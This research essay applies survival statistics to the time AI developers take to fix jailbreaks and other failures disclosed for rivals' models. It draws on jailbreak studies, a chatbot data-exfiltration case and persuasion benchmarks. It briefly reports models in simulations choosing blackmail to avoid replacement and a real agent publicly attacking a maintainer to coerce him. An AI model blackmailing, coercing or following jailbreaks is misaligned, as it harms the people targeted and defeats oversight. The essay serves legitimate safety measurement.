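# Measuring how long AI developers take to fix failures their rivals have made public

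## What the lag is and why anyone would measure it

Large AI models from different companies often share the same weaknesses. When one company or an outside researcher publishes a failure, the other companies can check their own models for it and fix it. Some do so quickly, some slowly and some not at all. The lag is the time from when others learn of a failure to when a rival's system measurably improves.

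FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI models for safety, built a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) that measures whether a model will try to persuade people of harmful things on request. In 2025 it said that disclosing this benchmark, together with its own adversarial testing of GPT-5, had led to fixes at OpenAI and Google. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, which is FAR.AI's own account of its influence, says those fixes made newer versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro safer. In February 2026, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reported the results of running the test again on recent models. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models now complied with almost no requests on extreme topics such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, without the testers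 needing any trick.

A failure mode is a repeatable way in which an AI system misbehaves, or in which someone can make it misbehave. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common reporting form, uses "flaw" for much the same thing, defining it as conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a safety or security policy. It uses "incident" only for a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. A failure mode may not have harmed anyone yet, so a tester can start timing the lag before any harm occurs.

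Disclosure is the moment others learn of a failure mode. It can be private, when a researcher writes to one or more companies, or public. A mitigation is any change to a model, to the filters around it or to its developer's practice that makes the failure rarer. The lag ends with a measured improvement rather than a mitigation because outsiders can test a model but often cannot see what its developer changed.

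### Why the number matters

The main reason to measure the lag is to compare how fast developers learn from each other's failures with how fast their models become more capable. Suppose a failure takes twelve months after publication to disappear from a rival's models, but the rival's models gain the capability that makes it dangerous in eight. For four months, the rival offers a model with both the capability and the failure.

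*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on AI systems that find and repair software flaws, compared models on twelve security benchmarks. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reached the scores of closed models about eight months later. The gap can be shorter. The open-weight GLM 5.3 came out four months after Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's own comparison, GLM 5.3 produced complete working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. Capabilities in fields other than software security may spread at a different pace.

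A failure that seems only theoretical in a weak model can also become serious in a stronger one with more freedom to act. In 2025 Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in simulated situations where misconduct was the only way to avoid replacement or reach a goal. Models from every developer chose misconduct at least some of the time. In a chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, the blackmail rates for five of the models ranged from 79% for DeepSeek-R1 to 96% for Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2026) later described a case outside the laboratory. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a charting library, rejected a code contribution from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. One episode can't establish that a developer had ignored a published lesson, but this one involved a similar kind of coercion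 and a real target.

Measuring the lag would also help settle a policy dispute. Longpre and colleagues found that companies and coordinators who receive a report of a flaw do not pass it on by default, so a researcher whose discovery affects five developers has to notify all five. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) proposes an independent clearing house for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should stop. The clearing house would alert all affected developers at once, give them a limited time to make repairs, and publish the time to fix for each model. If rivals already fix published failures within weeks, it would do little to speed up repairs, though it might still give researchers a safe place to report. The case for it is much stronger if rivals take a year or never respond.

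### Six dates and the lags between them

At least six dates matter in the history of a flaw. In an invented case set in 2026, a researcher finds a flaw on 1 January and tells the developer of the affected model on 15 January. Rival developers hear of it privately on 1 March, and the researcher publishes on 1 May. One rival deploys a fix on 1 June, and on 1 September an outside tester runs the attack again and finds that it now seldom works.

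| From | To | Days | What the interval measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Developer told | 14 | Speed of the finder's report |
| Developer told | Rivals told | 45 | Speed of the warning between companies |
| Rivals told | Rival's fix deployed | 92 | Rival's response to a private warning |
| Public | Rival's fix deployed | 31 | Rival's response to publication |
| Rivals told | Improvement measured | 184 | Lag from private disclosure |
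| Public | Improvement measured | 123 | Lag from public disclosure |
| Rival's fix deployed | Improvement measured | 92 | Delay that the tester adds |

Someone who wants to praise this rival can report a lag of 31 days and a critic can report 184, both without an arithmetical error. The 31-day figure leaves out the 61 days when the rival already had a private warning, and the 184-day figure includes three months when nobody ran a test. A lag therefore means little unless whoever reports it states its start and end dates.

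The dates need not fall in this order either. In *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures*, Heng, Ma and colleagues (2024) reconstructed by hand the histories of 312 flaws in Java software. The fix came before the public announcement in 86% of them and after it in 6%. The rest lacked either a fix or an announcement. Measuring the lag from announcement to fix would therefore give a negative number for most of these flaws.

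Disclosure rules can even set that number in advance. Project Zero (2019), Google's team that searches for unknown flaws, gives a product's maker 90 days to release a fix. If the maker meets that deadline, Project Zero publishes its report 30 days after the fix. The lag measured from publication would then be minus 30 days, whether the company needed one week or eleven.

In an early case from 2023, a security researcher found that hostile content could make chatbots leak data from a user's conversation. The researcher reported the flaw to Microsoft on 8 April, and Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* dates Microsoft's fix to 15 June, 68 days later. OpenAI learned of the same class of flaw in ChatGPT on 9 April. Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)* reports that OpenAI's first decision was "won't fix". The researcher ended the write-up of Microsoft's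 fix by hoping it would encourage OpenAI to follow. OpenAI began to act later that year, but Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes a partial measure that at first covered only the web version. The two companies had very different lags even though they learned of the flaw one day apart, and the length of OpenAI's lag depends on whether a partial measure counts as a fix.

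### What software security already measures

Software security has worked on this problem for decades. In 2015 Kymberlee Price and Jake Kouns presented the Vulnerability Timeline and Exposure Metrics framework, usually shortened to VTEM. As Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, describe it, the framework names nine dates:

- someone introduces the flaw into the code;
- someone discovers it;
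- the vendor, the maker of the software, learns of it;
- the vendor acknowledges the report;
- the vendor releases a solution;
- the flaw becomes public;
- a third party releases a solution;
- someone publishes a working exploit;
- an organisation that uses the software installs the solution.

VTEM defines each measure as the time between two of these dates. Vendor response time runs from notification to acknowledgement. Time to patch runs from notification to the vendor's solution, and total time to patch runs from discovery to that solution. An organisation's time of exposure runs from when the solution appeared to when the organisation installed it.

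Bonhomme and Dulaunoy tried to compute such intervals from public records for 3,758 software flaws with evidence of exploitation. They kept each measure separate because figures from a measure whose starting point varies can't be compared. They left the interval from exploitation to patch open when no fix was on record. They could not compute vendor response time for any flaw, since the records did not include the date on which the vendor learned of it. The median wait from public disclosure to a fix was 13.3 days among flaws fixed after disclosure. The median wait from recorded exploitation to a fix was 7.6 days among flaws fixed after exploitation, based on only 59 flaws.

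In an early version of their data, one feed had also wrongly recorded the publication of exploit code as an actual attack, which affected 40% of the exploitation dates. Correcting the error reduced the median time from exploitation to a later fix from 39.5 days to 10.6, with no change to the formula.

The longest consistent series comes from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme of the security company TrendAI that reports flaws to vendors. The programme's *Disclosure Policy* gives a vendor that responds to the first contacts 120 days to address the flaw. After that, the programme publishes a limited advisory unless it grants an extension, which is rare. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories and measured the days from report to release. The median was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

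That steadiness is striking because the number of published software flaws more than doubled in 2026. The paper interprets it as a sign that vendors have kept meeting the deadline. But a median supports a weaker claim, because nearly half of the repairs could have taken more than 120 days in a year with a median of 119. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, though the data covered only six weeks and 28 cases.

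The series also counts only flaws that vendors fixed. Other figures from Lbath and colleagues show that 165 (about 5%) of the 3,216 reports Anthropic had sent directly to outside software maintainers had led to a fix by November 2026. The median time to fix for those 165 might look short, but it would leave out the other 3,051.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

A model's improvement is a change in a rate, whereas a software patch has a version number and a release date, and anyone can check whether a computer runs the patched version. Testers usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. If that share falls from 60% to 20%, the model has improved, but whether the developer has fixed the failure depends on a threshold that someone has to choose. The date of the change is also uncertain, because a tester who sees 60%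 in March and 20% in September knows only that it happened between the two tests. And a later model can lose the gain, as Gemini did in FAR.AI's persuasion test.

Software repairs can also be incomplete. When a first patch turns out to be faulty, the Zero Day Initiative sets a shorter deadline of 30, 60 or 90 days, depending on how severe the flaw is and how close attackers are to using it. It can base that deadline on a particular patch that did not work. With an AI model, a failure may become rarer without any announced patch.

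The greater difference is that a rival AI developer must devise its own fix. In late 2021, a severe flaw was found in Log4j, a logging component that many Java programs use. More than 35,000 software packages needed an update, and 18,560 of them needed a second because the first fix was incomplete, according to figures that Heng and colleagues cite. Those packages shared the defective code, so the maintainers of Log4j could repair it for all of them. A rival AI developer runs a different model from the one in which the failure first appeared. It receives a description of the failure, or at best a set of examples, and must reproduce it in its own system before fixing it. Its model may have failed at a different rate from the start, or never failed, in which case there is no lag to measure.

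None of VTEM's nine dates covers this situation, because the framework follows one flaw in one body of code. The AI case requires adding "rivals told" and "rival's fix deployed." The closest software parallel is a report of a flaw that affects several vendors at once. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has handled such reports since 1988, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave model their clearing house on the center.

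The phrase "the rival's model" is ambiguous. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that, to repair a flaw, they need to know the model, its version and how the user reached it. A name such as Claude covers several families of models, which run in different modes and can be reached through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. A fix may apply to only one of these, as OpenAI's did in 2023.

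VTEM's last date, when the user installs the fix, barely applies to models that run on the developer's own computers, because an update there reaches everyone who uses that service. It does apply to open-weight models, because anyone who has downloaded an old version can keep running it, with the failure intact, long after the developer has released a better one.

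## How to calculate the lag from repeated tests

To measure a lag, a tester runs the same attack on a rival's models at intervals and notes when the success rate has fallen far enough to count as a fix. The result depends largely on how big a drop the tester requires and how the tester treats rivals whose rates never fall that far.

### What counts as an improvement

The endpoint is the test result that ends the measured lag. A rival reaches it when the success rate of attacks on its model falls below a preset level, or by a preset fraction, and stays that low at the next test. Reaching the endpoint doesn't prove that the weakness is gone, since an adaptive attack may still succeed. It also doesn't prove that the disclosure caused the improvement. Showing that requires a comparison with held-back attacks.

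In an invented example, an attack succeeds against one rival in 80% of attempts on the day of disclosure, 70% on day 30, 38% on day 90, 18% on day 180 and 4% on day 365.

| Endpoint | First test that meets it |
|---|---|
| Below 75% | Day 30 |
| Half the starting rate | Day 90 |
| Below 20% | Day 180 |
| Below 5% | Day 365, with no later test to confirm it |

A tester who picks the endpoint after seeing these results can report a lag of one month or of twelve.

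The 75% threshold comes from FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which calls a jailbreak universal when it succeeds in more than 75% of attempts in at least one field of misuse. The threshold is sensible for judging whether an attacker has a dependable tool, but lenient for defining a repair, because a rival that cut the attack's success rate from 80% to 70% would count as having fixed the failure.

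A fixed level also favours rivals that started close to it. If the level is 10%, a rival that began at 12% has to improve far less than one that began at 90%. Requiring a fractional fall, such as a halving, treats them more evenly, but a rival that fell from 90% to 45% would meet it despite still failing often. Requiring both a halving and a rate below 10% reduces both problems.

Some models also give unsafe answers when nobody attacks them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons, found that the systems it tested gave unsafe responses to an average of 11.08% of plain requests and 18.65% of requests that used a jailbreak. A system with those rates could not get its unsafe response rate below 10% by blocking the jailbreaks alone. The benchmark therefore reports the gap between the two rates, here 7.57 percentage points. Using this gap as the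 endpoint isolates what the attack adds, but the gap would also shrink if a new model answered plain requests less safely.

The number of attempts per request also matters. Suppose a developer cuts the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 20% to 5%. A test with one attempt per request would show a 75% fall in the success rate. But an attacker who can make 50 independent attempts would still succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%, compared with almost 100% before.

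*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) tracked the security of code from successive versions of several model families, and its conclusions depended on how it measured security. It measured both whether a single sample of code was secure and whether any of 50 samples was. Google's newest models significantly narrowed the gap between working code and secure code only on the 50-sample measure. For Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, the gap widened at the middle version, again only on that measure. Comparing only the first and newest versions would have missed this widening.

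### The sampling error of a success rate

A success rate from a limited number of attempts is an estimate. If p is the rate and n the number of independent attempts, its standard error is

standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

If the measured rate is 10% over 100 attempts, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 16%. Halving the error takes four times as many attempts.

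The endpoint includes a second test because a rival can score below the threshold by chance. A rival with a true rate of 12% will score below 10% in about 23% of tests with 100 attempts, but will do so twice in a row only about 5% of the time.

The standard error of a drop between two tests is the square root of the sum of the two tests' squared standard errors. With 100 attempts in each test, a drop from 60% to 20% has a standard error of 6.3 points and is far too large to be due to chance. A drop from 14% to 8% has a standard error of 4.4 points, and chance alone could easily produce it.

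The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but repeated answers to the same prompt are not. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) scored ten answers to each prompt on a scale from 0 to 1. For most prompts all ten scores were the same, but for nearly one in five they ranged from 0 to 1. Ten answers to each of 100 prompts therefore give more information than one answer to each of 100 prompts, but less than one answer to each of 1,000. At a success rate of 20%, the standard error is between 1.3 and 4 percentage points. A tester can estimate it more precisely by repeatedly resampling whole prompts, with all their answers, and measuring how much the success rate varies.

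Running more attempts does not correct errors by the judge, often another language model, that decides whether each attack succeeded. Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, checked such a judge against human labels on 749 cases and found that it disagreed with them in 17.1%. If a judge wrongly marks 5% of refusals as successful attacks, a perfectly repaired model will still show a success rate of about 5%. Changing the judge halfway through a series is worse, since a stricter judge can make an unchanged model appear repaired. The judge in *JailMeter* (2026), for instance, counts only answers with concrete and complete content that serves the original request, not those that merely sound willing.

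### Rivals that have not fixed the failure yet

Some rivals will still fail when testing stops. Their lags are unknown but longer than the time from the failure's publication to the last test, so statisticians call them censored. If a rival fixes the failure, its lag is also censored, because the fix happened at an unknown time between two tests.

In a hypothetical example, six rivals all fail on the day of disclosure, and a tester checks them again on days 30, 90, 180 and 365. Once a rival passes, it passes every later test.

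| Rivals | Last failed test | First passed test | What the tester knows about the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 0 | Day 30 | Between 0 and 30 days |
| 1 | Day 30 | Day 90 | Between 30 and 90 days |
| 2 | Day 90 | Day 180 | Between 90 and 180 days |
| 2 | Day 365 | None | More than 365 days |

A simple average of the days on which the four repaired rivals first passed, (30 + 90 + 180 + 180) / 4 = 120 days, contains two errors. Leaving out the two slowest rivals makes the figure too low, and dating every repair to the test that found it makes the figure too high.

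The standard way to correct the first error is the survival curve from Kaplan and Meier's *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (1958). Their example shows how far off an estimate can be when an analyst drops the unfinished cases. In it, 100 items go on test at the start of 1955, and 15 are still working two years later. Another 1,000 items go on test at the start of 1956, and 250 of them are still working when the study ends. If the analyst ignores those 250, the estimated share of items that last two years is 1.8%, which Kaplan and Meier call absurd. Their method gives 12.7%, close to the 15% in the first group.

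Applied to lags, the method estimates S(t), the share of rivals still failing after t days:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … , with one factor for each date up to t on which a rival is first seen to pass

Here d is the number of rivals that first pass on that date, and n is the number still failing and still under test just before it. In the example, S(180) = 5/6 × 4/5 × 2/4, or one third. A rival that withdraws a model that still fails counts in n until the withdrawal and is left out of later factors, and the withdrawal does not count as a repair.

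The second error comes from dating each event to the check that found it. In simulated studies of roundworm lifespans, *The Replica Set Method is a Robust, Accurate, and High-Throughput Approach* found that this lengthened the estimated average lifespan by about half the time between checks, or a day and a half when checks were three days apart. On that basis, someone who tests AI models every six months would overestimate the lag by about three months. Testing more rivals would not help much. In the simulations of *On Window Mean Survival Time With Interval‐Censored Data*, larger samples hardly changed the bias from using the late end of each interval, though they reduced the bias of two other methods.

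One of those other methods was the Turnbull estimator, which *The Empirical Distribution Function with Arbitrarily Grouped, Censored, and Truncated Data* (Turnbull, 1976) introduced for data of this kind, including events that periodic inspections can place only between two dates. It finds the survival curve S under which the observed intervals are most likely. *Robust Survival Estimation under Interval Censoring* (2025) writes the probability that an event falls between times L and R as S(L) − S(R). The six rivals' intervals do not overlap, so the estimator gives each interval a probability equal to the share of rivals in it. The share still failing is 83% on day 30, 67% on day 90, and 33% on days 180 and 365.

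The median lag is between 90 and 180 days, because the curve passes 50% in that interval, and we can't narrow it further from these data. A straight line between the two points gives a median of 135 days, but this assumes that repairs were spread evenly over the three months. A Kaplan-Meier curve that uses the date of the first passed test as the repair date gives 180 days, the latest possible value.

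The calculation takes more steps when intervals overlap. Suppose a seventh rival fails on day 0, misses two tests and passes on day 180. Its repair could have happened in any of the first three intervals. Turnbull's procedure starts with a guess, such as equal probability for every interval, and splits the seventh repair among the three in proportion to those probabilities. It then recalculates the probabilities from the new totals and repeats until they stop changing. Here a quarter of the seventh repair ends up in each of the first two intervals and half in the third, where the tester already knew of two repairs.

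The mean is harder to calculate than the median because two lags have no end date. Kaplan and Meier recommend limiting the mean to a chosen time and reporting it with the share of cases that last longer. With a limit of 365 days, both unrepaired rivals count as 365. If every repair came as early as the tests allow, the lags are 0, 30, 90, 90, 365 and 365 days, and their mean is about 157 days. The mean rises to about 202 days if every repair came as late as possible. In both cases, a third of the rivals are still failing at the end. Even the lower mean is well above the 120 days from the obvious calculation.

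Six rivals is also a small sample. If they were drawn at random from all developers and a third were still failing, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from 4% to 78%. *Nonparametric predictive inference for interval-censored data* (2026) allows for small samples by, in effect, adding one more rival whose repair could come at any time. On day 120, between 33% and 67% of the six rivals are still failing, depending on when the two repairs in that interval happened. Adding the extra rival widens the range to between 29% and 71%. If the six are the only developers of interest, this small-sample uncertainty matters for predicting how fast they will fix the next failure, but not for measuring how fast they fixed this one.

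All these methods assume that the test dates and the reasons cases leave the test are unrelated to the lag. Kaplan and Meier warned that this assumption needs careful checking. It would be false if a developer withdrew a model because of the failure, or if testers ran a new test only when they heard rumours of a fix. Publishing a fixed test schedule beforehand, and keeping to it, prevents the second problem.

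The day-0 test is just as important, because only a test on or before the day of disclosure can show whether a rival had the failure to begin with. If a rival is first tested on day 60 and passes, it may have fixed the failure within those 60 days or may never have had it.

### When a failure comes back

Kaplan and Meier wrote about deaths, which happen once, but a repaired AI model can fail again in its next version. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports matched automated attacks on three of Anthropic's models. Resistance improved markedly from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Fable 5, but most of the gain disappeared in the minor update, Fable 5.1. An analysis that stopped at the first passed test would have recorded a repair at Fable 5 and missed the later decline.

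The endpoint's confirming test catches a relapse only if it happens by the next test after the first pass. If the rival that passed on day 90 in the six-rival example fails again on days 180 and 365, it counts as never having improved. Three of the six are then still failing on day 365, and the capped mean rises to between 213 and 248 days. If it instead passes on days 90 and 180 and fails only on day 365, it counts as repaired and its lag is unchanged.

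A tester can handle a late relapse by timing the second repair separately. A simpler measure is the share of the year that each rival spent failing the test. It shows how long users were exposed to the weakness, but it doesn't distinguish developers who were slow to fix the failure from those who fixed it quickly and then lost the fix.

### What one day's testing can show

Most published comparisons test each model only once, but a single test can still put a bound on the lag. The age of a published attack that still works is a lower bound. For example, if an attack became public on 1 January and works against a rival's current model on 1 November, the rival's lag is at least 304 days. If an attack no longer works, and an earlier test showed that it once did, its age is an upper bound.

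The lower bound holds only if the fix lasts. For example, a test of Gemini 3 Pro alone would have missed the persuasion fix that FAR.AI reported in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Running several old attacks on the same day gives more information. Suppose a tester tries four published attacks that all once worked on the same rival. The attacks published two and nine months ago still work, but those published five and fourteen months ago don't. Turnbull's method then gives a curve with no attacks fixed by two months after publication, half fixed by five months, and the other half fixed between nine and fourteen months. A curve from four attacks is very rough, but it takes only one day of testing.

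The curve is reliable only if a developer takes about as long to fix old attacks as new ones. Kaplan and Meier describe a similar problem in medicine, where surgeons change their technique partway through a study and only the recent patients benefit. A developer that set up a fast repair team last year may fix new attacks in weeks and leave old ones alone. Testers can also bias the curve by picking old attacks because they have heard that these still work. The lower bounds will then be correct for those attacks but unrepresentative of the rest.

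### Days, releases or capability

Days are the most natural unit because they match disclosure deadlines and measure how long people face a weakness. But the pace of AI development has changed so much that the same number of days can mean quite different things. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, its Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and a model has typically kept it for about seven weeks. A lag of 180 days would have lasted about half of GPT-4's lead, but would now span three or four changes of leader.

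The lead has recently changed even faster on another ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026, and PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reported that the model ranked first. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 followed twelve days later, on 9 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that it had overtaken Carbon.

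Developers change much of a model's behaviour when they train a new version, so a tester can also measure the lag in releases. JailMeter lists 11 jailbreak methods by publication date and 12 Llama and GPT models by release date, and finds that success rates generally fall in newer models. A reader can use these dates to count the releases from an attack's publication until a model resists it. The count should exclude models released before the attack was published, because their developers could not yet have read about it.

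Releases are unevenly spaced, though. Epoch AI's table lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro 93 days apart, while TecAdmin's list has Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen two days apart. A lag of one release could therefore mean two days or three months. Counting releases also makes a developer that seldom releases anything look faster than it is, and it misses changes to the filters between versions.

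The third unit, growth in capability, most closely matches the reason for measuring the lag. Suppose OpenAI and DeepSeek both left a failure in place from December 2025 to April 2026. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI gained 4.9 points in 133 days, from 153.8 with GPT-5.2 to 158.6 with GPT-5.5. DeepSeek gained 3.1 points in 144 days, from V3.2 to V4 Pro. The lag in days would be much the same, but OpenAI's models would have gained about 60% more points than DeepSeek's with the failure still present.

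That comparison is imprecise because Epoch AI's uncertainty range for each of these four scores is more than nine points wide, so over a few months the error can be larger than the gain. Capability units suit lags of a year or more. Whichever unit a tester prefers, it makes sense to publish the test dates, because readers can convert dates into releases or index points but can't recover the dates from a count of releases.

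### "Time" in studies of repeated attacks

Researchers have already applied survival analysis to jailbreaks, but Topol's paper measures "time" as the number of times a tester sends the same prompt to the same model, not how long a developer takes to fix a failure. Topol sent 60 harmful prompts to three small models, Phi-3 Mini, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, and repeated each prompt up to ten times or until the model complied. After ten tries, 48% of the prompts had still not worked on Phi-3 Mini, compared with 90% on Llama 3.2 and 93% on Qwen3. The models did not change during the test, which could be run in an afternoon.

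Survival also has the opposite meaning in a curve of lags. The event is a repair, so a high curve means that most rivals still have the failure, whereas a high curve in Topol's work is good because the event there is a successful attack.

The paper also shows how easily unfinished cases get left out. It gives the median time to a jailbreak for Phi-3 Mini as two tries. But its own curve shows that 57% of the 60 prompts still hadn't worked after five tries and 48% still hadn't after ten, so the median over all the prompts must lie between six and ten. It also gives a median of two tries for Llama 3.2, although 90% of the prompts never worked. Both medians seem to cover only the successful prompts, which is the same mistake as averaging the lag over only the rivals that have fixed the failure.

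*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) counts the different attack strategies a tester tries before one succeeds. It summarises the results with the area under the curve of successes up to a fixed number of strategies, which is closely related to the capped mean. FAR.AI's leaderboard measures attacks in money. Where its testers found no universal jailbreak, it gives the cost of finding one as "more than" some amount, so that cost is also a censored observation.

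Measures of how well a model resists attack, such as the number of tries a jailbreak takes, can help to calculate the lag in days if a tester repeats them on fixed dates. A rival's model might count as improved once the median number of tries rises above ten and stays there at the next test. The lag would then be the number of days between the failure's publication and that improvement.

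## The view that developers fix published failures within months

On this view, once an attack is public, developers usually add it to their training data or filters, and within a few months it seldom works on any leading model. No researcher seems to have defended this claim in full. The strongest case for it combines repeated tests of ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, an experiment on how many examples a defence needs, and the British government's measurements of how long its experts take to break new models.

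A company can run a published attack on its own model the same day. It may not even need to read the publication, because people who learn of a trick that works on one chatbot are likely to try it on others, and a rival that monitors its own service will see the attempts. If the same attacks reach every developer, and developers respond quickly to attacks on their own models, then rivals should also be quick to fix failures first shown on other models. There is good evidence that OpenAI responded within months to attacks on ChatGPT, but much less that any company responded to attacks first shown on another company's model.

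### Shared jailbreaks on successive versions of GPT-3.5

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. They sorted the jailbreaks into groups of similar prompts and took five from each of 11 major groups, including each group's earliest and latest. They then asked each of 390 forbidden questions five times with each of these 55 prompts, for a total of 107,250 attempts.

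OpenAI kept three dated versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, available at the same time, so the researchers could compare them directly. They added 129 prompts from smaller groups as a check. The table gives the share of forbidden questions that each version answered.

| GPT-3.5 version | No jailbreak | 55 prompts from major groups | 129 prompts from smaller groups |
|---|---|---|---|
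| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

The attacks worked about as often in June as in March, but far less often by November, when 39 of the 55 prompts worked less than 10% of the time. If one of those 39 had been posted on 1 February 2023 and still worked on the June version, its lag would be between 132 and 278 days, or roughly four to nine months. That fits the view that developers fix published failures within months, but the versions are too far apart to show whether OpenAI acted quickly or slowly. The overall success rate also narrowly misses an endpoint that requires it to halve and fall below 10%.

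OpenAI had not said what it changed. Shen and colleagues inferred that it had added a safeguard, because the November version refused even simple arithmetic when the question came with one of the blocked prompts. The first column of the table supports this inference. The model answered forbidden questions asked plainly as often as before, so it had apparently learned to recognise the jailbreaks rather than the harmful requests. In November a forbidden question was four times as likely to get an answer without a jailbreak as with one.

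That kind of safeguard is quick to build and easy to get around. When the researchers lightly reworded the prompts, the success rate of the most effective prompt rose from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. Three of the prompts from smaller groups still worked more than 80% of the time without rewording.

A second study, *All in How You Ask for It* (2024), tested the same three versions with different handwritten jailbreaks and found a much weaker repair. The jailbreaks' success rate fell from 77.2% in March to 66.1% in June and 51.3% in November, a drop of about a third. If a fix means at least halving the success rate, this drop doesn't count, while the one Shen and colleagues found easily does. The study also tried a method that writes new jailbreaks for each version it attacks, which succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three.

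A company's response could also differ between two of its models. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, ran the most popular jailbreak from a large public collection on the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. With the jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 78% of the sensitive questions in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5 answered 100% and 96%. OpenAI clearly had a way to make this attack succeed less often by June, but GPT-3.5 remained almost as vulnerable.

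*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) tested successive versions of a well-known family of jailbreaks and found that the older ones worked less often, while the newest worked in all 200 attempts. The paper attributed this to OpenAI gradually noticing the family and beginning to block it, which pushed users to write new versions. The older prompts may have been worse from the start, since the study did not run them on an older model. If the paper's explanation is right, OpenAI was blocking each published prompt within months without fixing the underlying weakness.

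### Fixes that arrived late or wore off

A company can have a better version ready without most of its customers using it. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks in early 2024. They found that all but one of their attack methods started to become less effective against GPT-3.5 on 16 February. Jailbreaks that people had written and shared online largely stopped working, while methods that generate new prompts automatically held up better.

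The apparent fast, broad repair was probably a switch between versions. Software that uses OpenAI's models can ask for a dated version or use a general name, such as "gpt-3.5-turbo", and OpenAI decides which version the general name points to. Until 16 February that name pointed to the version of June 2023. OpenAI then switched it to a version from January 2024, skipping the one from November 2023, which had already resisted most of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tried. Customers who used the general name therefore kept the weaker model for 102 days after the date of the November version. OpenAI's measured lag would differ between these customers and those who asked for dated versions.

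GPT-4 hardly changed in the same fortnightly tests, with minor declines for two of the methods. Its general name still referred to the June 2023 version, the newer of the two on which Chen, Zaharia and Zou had tested a popular jailbreak. Chu and colleagues used the same jailbreak and measured a success rate of 62%, double the 31% in the earlier study. The questions probably explain much of the gap, because GPT-4 would answer 38% of those used by Chu and colleagues without any attack. A tester who compared the two figures would conclude that GPT-4 had become twice as vulnerable, although the model had not changed.

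Later versions were sometimes weaker than earlier ones. In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) ran three automated jailbreak methods on dated versions of several model families. They later extended the study to newer models. Of the three GPT-3.5 versions, the one from November 2023 refused the most attacks, and the one from January 2024 was weaker. Similarly, on one of the three methods, the April 2024 version of GPT-4 refused the fewest attacks of the four versions tested. In the GPT-4o family, the newest version generally did best, which the researchers attributed to the attention jailbreaks were getting in 2024.

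One reason OpenAI may have given up some of GPT-3.5's protection is that the November repair had made the model less useful. Liu and colleagues also asked each version to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative. The November version got 19% right, compared with 74% and 87% for the other two, partly because it often ignored the required answer format. They suspected that new safety systems had damaged its performance on ordinary tasks, but they could not see inside the model to check.

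These results weaken the claim that published failures stay fixed. They are compatible with the milder claim that OpenAI made widely shared jailbreaks less successful within a year of their appearance. Every study that tested such prompts on successive versions found at least some decline.

### What the early tests show about rivals

All the repeated jailbreak tests described so far were run on OpenAI's models. They show OpenAI repairing its own models after public attacks, but measuring the lag requires evidence of repairs by a different company.

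Shen and colleagues took the starting measurement that a study of rivals needs. They found that jailbreaks written for ChatGPT also worked on models from other developers. The most effective prompt succeeded 91.0% of the time on Google's PaLM 2, 97.3% on ZhipuAI's ChatGLM and 95.0% on Vicuna, from the research group LMSYS. The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI, ZhipuAI, LMSYS and Databricks, whose model they had also tested. Only LMSYS had acknowledged the report by the time they submitted the paper. But they repeated their tests only on GPT-3.5, so the study doesn't show whether the other models improved.

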